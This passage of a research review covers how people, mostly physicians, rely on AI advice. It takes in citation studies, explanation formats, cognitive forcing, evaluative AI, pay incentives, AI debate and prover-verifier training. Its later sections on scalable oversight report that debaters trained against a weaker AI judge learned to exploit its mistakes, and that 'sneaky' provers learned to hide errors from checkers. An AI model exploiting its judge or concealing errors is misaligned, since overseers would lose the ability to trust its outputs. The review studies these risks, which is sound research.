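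The published counts suggest that the gain did not come from physicians having a second try. In 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and none of these ended with the right answer. A second try could still in theory have contributed, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

Chanda and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. The first measure, adoption of right advice, covers only the decisions where the physician started out wrong and CORA was right, and gives the share in which she switched to CORA's answer. The other, resistance to wrong advice, covers only the decisions where she started out right and CORA was wrong, and gives the share in which she kept her answer. In the notation of the eight reliance patterns,

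adoption of right advice = 011 / (011 + 010)

resistance to wrong advice = 101 / (101 + 100).

In this experiment, physicians were initially wrong while CORA was right in 171 cases, and they switched in 110 of them, an adoption rate of 64.3 percent. They were initially right while CORA was wrong in 48 cases, and they kept their answer in 31, a resistance rate of 64.6 percent. Always following CORA would have produced 100 percent adoption and 0 percent resistance, and always ignoring it would have produced the reverse.

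The two rates look very different once they are split by what the physician thought of the citations.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one passage judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted right advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians were misled by passages that discussed the right disease or drug but did not settle the question.

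Every answer in the experiment came with citations, so the table can't show whether citations lower doctors' resistance to CORA's advice. Its columns depend on how each physician judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer. If she already doubted her own answer, that doubt may explain both why she saw support in a passage and why she switched. The resistance figures also rest on 48 decisions, with 95 percent intervals of 17 to 53 percent for the 35 percent figure and 79 to 100 percent for the 92 percent figure. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers would have to randomly assign supportive passages, irrelevant passages or none.

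The physicians' behaviour was also more sensible than the drop in resistance suggests. When at least two of three physicians found a supportive passage for an answer, CORA was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise, so apparent support was evidence that CORA was right. In 144 decisions, a physician saw a supportive passage and either she or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of these, while the physicians ended up right in 101. They would have done better overall by switching to CORA's answer every time, even though that would have meant following it in all 23 cases where it was wrong. Under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded definition, most of the 15 harmful switches would probably count as reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

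The physicians had no way to tell a passage that settles a question from one that is merely on the same topic. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a more decisive passage. A young woman with a racing heartbeat also has poorly controlled asthma. The AI first considers the standard drug, adenosine, then finds a guideline that warns against it for patients with reactive airways, and recommends verapamil instead. A doctor can check this by confirming that the patient has asthma and that the guideline gives the warning.

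Three physicians judged 315 cases for Yan and colleagues and preferred this kind of reasoning, with its visible searches and calculations, in 84 percent of them. But they also ranked some of the AI's wrong answers as the ones they would most willingly adopt. Because they were ranking outputs rather than treating patients or answering the cases themselves, the study is better evidence of what doctors find trustworthy than of whether they would catch an error.

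### Bare answers, lists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

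| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The last column has ranges because the researchers separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists gave the first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong.

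Spitzer and colleagues report these gains, but their text doesn't give each group's accuracy. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted at least 91 percent of GPT-4's 16 right diagnoses, so they must have scored at least 73 percent. They scored below 80 percent, because GPT-4 alone beat every group. Radiologists without AI scored 12.2 points lower than they did, so between 60 and 68 percent.

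In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed about 30 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and about as many when they saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation (last column of the table). They also accepted right diagnoses at similar rates in both groups. These rates give little support to the paper's conclusion that reading the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Part of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage may come from GPT-4 itself, which got one more of the 20 patients right when it reasoned step by step. That patient could account for up to 5 points.

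The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But they found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy for these patients was 90 percent with a single diagnosis, 96 percent with the list and 94 percent with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers point out that this second analysis leaves out the patients for whom the format could have mattered most.

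The evidence against the list is stronger. Radiologists who saw it usually gave its first diagnosis even when that diagnosis was wrong, although the right one was second in three of those seven cases. This is surprising because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. However, the comparison rests on very few patients. GPT-4 was wrong about four when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave the list, and these were not all the same patients.

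A smaller experiment separated the reasoning from the diagnoses more directly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients each, all with rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each patient alone, again after seeing a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after reading its reasoning. With the list, recently qualified doctors and specialists in other fields improved so much that they no longer differed significantly from the blood specialists, who did not improve significantly. No group improved significantly further after reading the reasoning.

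When the list did not include the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not change that. This is partly due to the design, because such a list gave the doctors no correct answer to adopt. They also read the reasoning only after answering twice, so it had less chance to influence them than in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, where radiologists saw it from the start. Both experiments are compatible with the view that a language model helps doctors mainly by naming the right disease.

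### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

In 2024, people were still surprised that a language model could do better than doctors who were using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources and GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

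One possible reason was that the doctors did not know how to question a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, therefore customised GPT-4 to manage the exchange. Seventy doctors pasted in the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. In one group, the AI gave its analysis before the doctor gave hers. In the other, the doctor answered first and the AI then gave a second opinion. The AI could also combine both analyses in a table, marking where they agreed and disagreed and criticising each diagnosis.

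The table below compares these results with those of the two 2026 experiments on citations and formats. CORA's own score comes from the published counts, which imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

| Experiment | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
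| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 60–68% | 73–80% | 80% |

None of these experiments showed synergy, unlike three of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between the doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. (Their abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, which appears to be the median; the average was 87.)

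Scores in the first three rows are points for reasoning, not shares of patients diagnosed correctly. Only 4 of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them, which language models do fluently. On the 4 points for diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second. With the AI as a second opinion, doctors improved on these points in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

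Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain in their trial to the customised system. They may be right, but the two trials took place at different times with different doctors. In the earlier trial, 32 percent of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one.

The trial also doesn't show that AI should generally go first. The AI scored 12 points higher than the doctors, so anything that drew them closer to its answers was likely to raise their scores. With a weaker AI, the same influence would do harm. The AI was also less independent when it went second, which made it less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes. Although the researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answer, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3 percent of matched cases where it went first.

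Broader reviews have found results similar to those in the table. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Results for treatment decisions may be similar. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which physicians managed patients better with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

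In an August 2026 *JAMA* article, summarised by epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues go further: they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, or doctors using AI, at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. This is a forecast, not a trial result, but the models in the table are old, and newer ones are harder to improve on. In the experiment, CORA used the language model Llama-4 Scout. With GPT-5 instead, it correctly answered 93 percent of a larger set of similar questions, more than ten percentage points above the doctors' score with CORA's help.

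### Training doctors to expect errors

Flawed AI advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI literacy. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in the subject. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

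Only about 70 percent of each group consulted the AI, so the average for the whole group probably understates the harm to a physician who read the flawed advice. Suppose, for example, that the flawed advice lowered a group's average by 7 points. If the 30 percent who never looked at it lost nothing, the others lost an average of 10 points.

The trial shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune to bad advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from language models after AI-literacy training. To measure how much training protects doctors, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then expose both groups to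 errors. A larger trial would also help. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and losing six matters when each group has only about 22 people.

### Good advice that doctors ignore

According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, controlled studies of AI second opinions by Cabitza and colleagues (2026) found that ignoring good advice was both more common and more consequential than following bad advice. Experiments that plant wrong advice make overreliance look like the main danger because they can only show how often doctors follow that advice.

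In the CORA experiment, physicians rejected CORA's right answer and stayed wrong 61 times, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. Yet they adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice at similar rates, both about 64 percent. The counts differ because CORA was right far more often than the physicians when they disagreed. An AI that is more accurate than the physicians will always be right more often in these cases.

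Expertise may make doctors more likely to reject correct advice. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe earlier research in which novices rely on advice too much because they detect fewer errors, while experts may rely on it too little. The confidence that helped the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resist wrong suggestions could also lead specialists to dismiss correct ones.

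Which failure matters more also depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If its doctors would work alone, they would have made the 61 errors anyway, but the AI caused the other 17. The hospital then has a strong reason to worry about the 17, especially if they are more dangerous. If it would instead use the AI's answer without review, the 61 are errors that the doctors introduced. An explanation could reduce both kinds of error, but a warning to be sceptical of AI would probably reduce the 17 and increase the 61.

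### Written cases, simulated AI and frequent errors

Most of these doctors read a description of a patient, with the relevant facts already selected. Everett and colleagues point out that in practice doctors have to take a history, examine the patient and decide which tests to order. They add that language models may have an unfair advantage on written cases because their training data includes many texts in that form.

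Written cases also remove one of the main reasons to expect synergy, which is that doctors can know things the AI doesn't. In a clinic, a doctor may know that a patient often forgets her tablets, or notice that she is more breathless than last week, when the AI has no record of either. In a written case, both receive the same information, so the doctor can improve on the AI's answer only by reasoning better or knowing more medicine. The experiments may therefore underestimate what doctors add to AI in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* came closer to practice by testing a voice system that made suggestions during simulated consultations, while the physician was still asking questions.

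Simulated AI creates a different problem, because the researchers decide which cases it gets wrong. A real AI often fails where the image is poor or the disease is unusual, and the doctor may be unsure there too. Doctors will catch more errors than they would in practice if researchers put the errors on easy cases, and fewer if the errors are unusually persuasive. The percentages in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists, but they don't predict how often a particular product would mislead them. The Spitzer, Everett and Chanda experiments avoided this problem by using mistakes the models actually made.

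Doctors' overall accuracy with AI advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. With 30 percent of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, their overall accuracy would be about 62 percent. If they responded the same way to an AI that was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would be about 77 percent, though they might become less alert to errors if the AI made fewer of them.

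CORA, by contrast, made its own mistakes at their natural rate, but the 736 decisions by 46 physicians included only 48 in which CORA gave a wrong answer to a physician who was initially right. If an AI erred once in a hundred cases, an experiment would need thousands of decisions to measure with any precision how often doctors resist wrong advice, and few doctors have time to take part.

These experiments also measured doctors' answers, not what happened to patients, and better decisions may not improve patients' outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that, in one large trial in working clinics, a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

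## Experiments on designs meant to make people check

An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. Some designers have therefore changed the procedure around the explanation rather than the explanation itself. They make people answer before seeing the AI's advice, replace the advice with evidence, pay people to think for themselves, or have a second AI argue against the first. Researchers usually judge these designs by how much they reduce overreliance, but that measure can be misleading.

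### Why lower overreliance is not enough

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers picked 12 houses, six of which their AI, a simple statistical model, had priced correctly. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third group saw evidence for and against all three prices, but not the AI's answer. The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's, including those of people who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

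| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Gap in points | *d′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 | 0.28 |
| The AI's evidence only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 | 0.61 |

Hiding the AI's answer cut overreliance by about 20 points, whether people saw only the AI's evidence or evidence on all three prices. But people who saw only the AI's evidence also agreed with the AI less often when it was right, and they ended up slightly worse than people who saw the answer at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw evidence on all three prices gave up few right answers and became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

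The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her general leaning towards one of them. If *H* is the share of right answers she accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that she can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A negative *c* means that she leans towards accepting. (The values in the table are approximate, because they come from group averages.)

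*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this theory to people who receive advice from an AI. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, it is best to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the advice. If the AI is more accurate, leaning towards acceptance gives better results. So a design that makes people more sceptical without raising *d′* can make their decisions worse when the AI is more accurate than they are.

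### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept advice, comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent and act on that instead of weighing each explanation.

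The 199 crowdworkers in the experiment saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose the best replacement, which had to be low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others worked under one of three forcing rules: they had to answer first and could then revise, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly between the three rules, so the table combines them.

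| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance substantially but hardly changed overall accuracy. People did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but they lost most of that gain by doing worse when its suggestions were right, which happened three times as often.

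Forcing seems to have made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones for the ingredient alone. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to about 19. For the complete answer, including the replacement, the gap was about 16 points without forcing and 15 with it. Even the improvement on the ingredient doesn't show that people read the explanations more carefully. People without any AI found the ingredient in 49 percent of the meals that the AI got wrong, so a rule that leads people to use their own knowledge of food will widen the gap by itself. People under forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who never had the AI.

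On average, users in this experiment showed only mild dislike of forcing, though later papers often add that users dislike it. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it. The difference was not significant, and both ratings were well above the 3.13 for working without AI. People did find the forcing designs more complex. A correlation across participants is stronger evidence that users' preferences can conflict with their performance. The more someone liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when its suggestion was wrong. A company that picks its interface by user ratings could therefore choose the one that catches the fewest errors.

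Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both groups find the ingredient, but only those who enjoy mental effort got significantly more answers completely right.

Newer tests have been less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites an experiment in which people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to complete it. They relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, but showing the full solution worked better still. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who had to answer before seeing the AI's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw the analysis first.

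Forcing might suit language models better if it directed people to a specific part of the output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Participants saw the AI's plan for the task and the resulting draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some did both.

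People who looked for assumptions overrelied least and people who imagined a failure overrelied most, but neither group differed significantly from people who faced no questions. Yet according to the abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who looked for assumptions were also the most accurate in the raw figures but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, where they did significantly worse than people who faced no questions. Until someone explains this reversal, the experiment doesn't support either design. Participants thought that imagining a failure had helped them more.

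### Evidence instead of advice

Forcing delays the AI's recommendation or requires effort from people to get it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most AI advice follows Bluster's pattern.

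Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI. A doctor who suspects a torn ligament would ask the system about "torn" and see the signs on the scan for and against a tear. She could then ask about "worn but intact" and compare the two. He bases this on research into expert decision-makers, who tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence about each one. When a recommendation comes first, people may fix on it and look only for evidence that supports it. Miller intends the approach for decisions that are important and infrequent enough to allow time for exploring, so it would not suit a radiologist with a hundred scans to read.

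Le and colleagues built their version, the third row in the table of house prices, from a quantity called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a feature *x*, such as the age of the house, it is

log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

If new houses are four times as common among expensive houses as among the rest, newness has a positive value, which means it counts in favour of a high price. A negative value means a feature counts against that price. People saw these values for each feature and each price, and weighed them themselves.

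This was the best result so far for evaluative AI. People in this group told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones better than the other groups, gave better probability estimates and took no longer. But the design only partly hid the AI's recommendation. When all the options are equally likely to begin with, the AI's answer is the option with the largest total weight, so anyone who adds up the evidence can work it out. For one house the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price, and every participant in a follow-up study chose that price. The AI was also wrong about half of the selected houses, which favours any design that makes people less likely to agree with the AI.

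*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) followed Miller's proposal more closely by letting people decide when to look at the evidence. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany were given 20 facts about each of four strangers and estimated the chance that each stranger earned more than the median income. They were paid more for better estimates, up to £6. The table gives their average squared error, which would be 0.25 for someone who always answered "50 percent".

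| What people saw | Average squared error | Seconds per person judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that the group with the buttons would do best, but it came last. The differences in error were not significant and each person made only four estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI does harm. But the design depends on people asking for the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 people with the buttons opened both sides every time, even though they were paid for accuracy.

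Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy scores might miss. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words, including misleading ones, and asked whether a certain theme was present. The AI's help, generated in advance with GPT-4, was right 70 percent of the time. Some people got a recommendation, some got a recommendation with an explanation or with tools for exploring alternatives, and some got only the tools and evidence. Here *H* and *F* refer to themes, not advice. *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of false themes that a person accepts.

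Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold *c* did. People who got recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI, and those who also got explanations needed the least. People who got evidence alone had about the same threshold as people without AI, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

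Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias and give the example of a forensic analyst who becomes too ready to declare a match. In their task, it may have been an improvement. The baseline threshold was about 1.16, which is very cautious. A person with a *d′* of 1 and that threshold would accept only 25 percent of real themes and 5 percent of false ones. At about 0.82, the threshold of the group that got explanations, the same person would accept 37 percent and 9 percent. If half of the themes are real, accuracy rises from 60 to 64 percent. The shift would be harmful where a false match sends someone to prison, so whether it counts as a bias depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

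### Paying people to think

People may skip checking because it doesn't pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a model. Suppose a worker earns γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and solving the task herself costs her effort worth λ. If she is right with probability *P*(H) and the AI with probability *P*(AI), she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

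*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β).

Because of the last term, she should sometimes accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than she is. Say a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of solving the task herself is worth 1 penny to her. She should then accept answers from an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, even if she would be right 85 percent of the time. Explanations and training can't remove this incentive, because she already knows both probabilities, but a bonus for solving the task correctly herself can. The bonus exactly cancels the effect of effort when it equals λ/*P*(H), here about 1.2 pence.

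In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Everyone saw the AI's answer and a rough level of its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves.

| Pay | Accepted without solving | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6p per right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it correctly | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
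| 3p, plus 6p for solving it correctly when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright but barely changed accuracy. The paper reports the one-point accuracy gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant (*t* = 5.04) but gives its size as 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60 people, a difference of that size would normally produce a *t* of about 0.5, well within chance. The method of weighting participants probably made the sample count as much larger than it was. The weighting also produced odd averages, such as the 13.0 percent in the table, which is lower than the figure for any of the three types of photograph that make up the total.

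The differences were larger within particular types of photograph. With the targeted bonus, accuracy rose from 50 to 57 percent on photographs that people judge more accurately than the AI does, and from 81 to 87 percent on those that the AI judges more accurately. People therefore improved both where they should overrule the AI and where they should follow it, which is what a designer wants. These results also need a replication with a conventional analysis.

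The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the bonus and 16.3 with ordinary pay, so an employer with a backlog might prefer ordinary pay.

When the bonus applied to every photograph, some people claimed it without thinking, by clicking "solve" and then entering the AI's answer. Answers entered after clicking "solve" matched the AI's 45 percent of the time with this bonus and 17 percent of the time under ordinary pay. Some of those matches must be honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the money. Yin and colleagues' scheme, which pays reviewers to catch planted errors, would be harder to exploit this way because copying the AI's answer never catches an error.

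### Two AIs that argue

If a person can't find the flaw in an AI's answer, another AI might find it for her. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

1. Two copies of the same model receive opposite answers to a question, one right and one wrong.
2. Each writes an argument for its answer.
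3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, usually for about three rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters decides which answer is right.

The debaters reduce the problem to a smaller question that the judge can settle without solving the whole problem herself. Suppose one debater says that a knee ligament is torn and points to a break in the fibres on image 41. The other replies that the break is only the edge of the slice and that the fibres continue on image 42. The doctor judging the debate can then look at two images instead of a hundred. She gets a checkable explanation in Fok and Weld's sense, and a debater with a strong incentive to show her where to check. A single model that argues both sides has no opponent, so it can raise objections that don't apply.

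Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. That may not be true when a false argument is so long and complicated that even the honest debater can't find the error, or when the judge has prejudices that a debater can exploit.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate, whose results conflict. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about long texts. Debate worked better when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. In that setting, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. This matters because persuasive AI might have been expected to mislead people. When the debaters had no such private information, judges often did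 no better than when they answered alone.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether claims about the disease were true. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both citing sources. For comparison, the judges also took part in what researchers call consultancy, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

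Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the single adviser. Among judges with mainstream views, debate's whole advantage came from leading them from a right answer to a wrong one less often. This happened in 8.6 percent of sessions with debate and 22.9 percent with the adviser, while both methods led them from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 percent. Among sceptical judges, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

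The comparison favours debate because the adviser was so often wrong. The published counts imply that judges accepted the adviser's answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent of the time when it was wrong. If judges behaved the same way with an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time, they would be more accurate with the adviser than with the debate. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, which is the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind. It is also slow, at about 11 minutes per session.

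Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics such as "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments with 507 people, each person judged a single case.

| What people experienced | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
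| Debate, then a weighted vote among judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from debate with voting were statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence than the abstract suggests. The percentages for debate match 38 of 92 people at the start and 53 at the end. The group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and its final score was not clearly better than guessing. The final scores for debate and for the single adviser are also close enough to differ by chance. The paper says the benefit carried over to related questions, but its test found no significant gain there.

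Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent. Developers would like to use AI judges in training, because people are too slow to judge millions of debates. Earlier work that Carro and colleagues cite found that debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

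### Training models to write for weaker readers

Another approach is to train the AI to give answers that are easier to check, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems, and a much weaker one, the verifier, to judge its solutions. The prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its right solutions in a "helpful" role or its wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. The sneaky role gave the verifier practice in spotting tricks.

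The training also affected how well people with little time could check the solutions. They became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. So training against a weak checker can produce either clearer reasoning or better-hidden errors, depending on what is rewarded.

Making a model's solutions easier to check also made the model worse at solving the problems, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by using two models. The first solves the problem and is kept fixed, while the second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to verify. In these experiments the rewriting improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but it has not yet been tested with human readers.

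Those tests should examine wrong solutions closely. A good translator must keep the solver's mistake in the clearer version, where a reader can find it. If it hides the mistake, readers will get the kind of fluent justification that makes wrong answers easier to accept.

### What each design gives up

For each design with suitable data, the table compares how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice with the design and with the arrangement it replaces. For debates, both figures are the share of judges who sided with the right debater, because there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject. The last column gives the AI error rate above which the design produces more correct verdicts than the arrangement it replaces, if people behave as they did in the experiment.

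| Change in design | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Pays off if the AI's error rate is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forcing added (ingredient only) | 72% → 67% | 36% → 52% | 24% |
| Forcing added (complete answer) | 46% → 41% | 70% → 74% | 54% |
| Answer hidden, AI's evidence kept | 82% → 59% | 26% → 46% | 54% |
| Answer replaced by evidence on every option | 82% → 76% | 26% → 47% | 24% |
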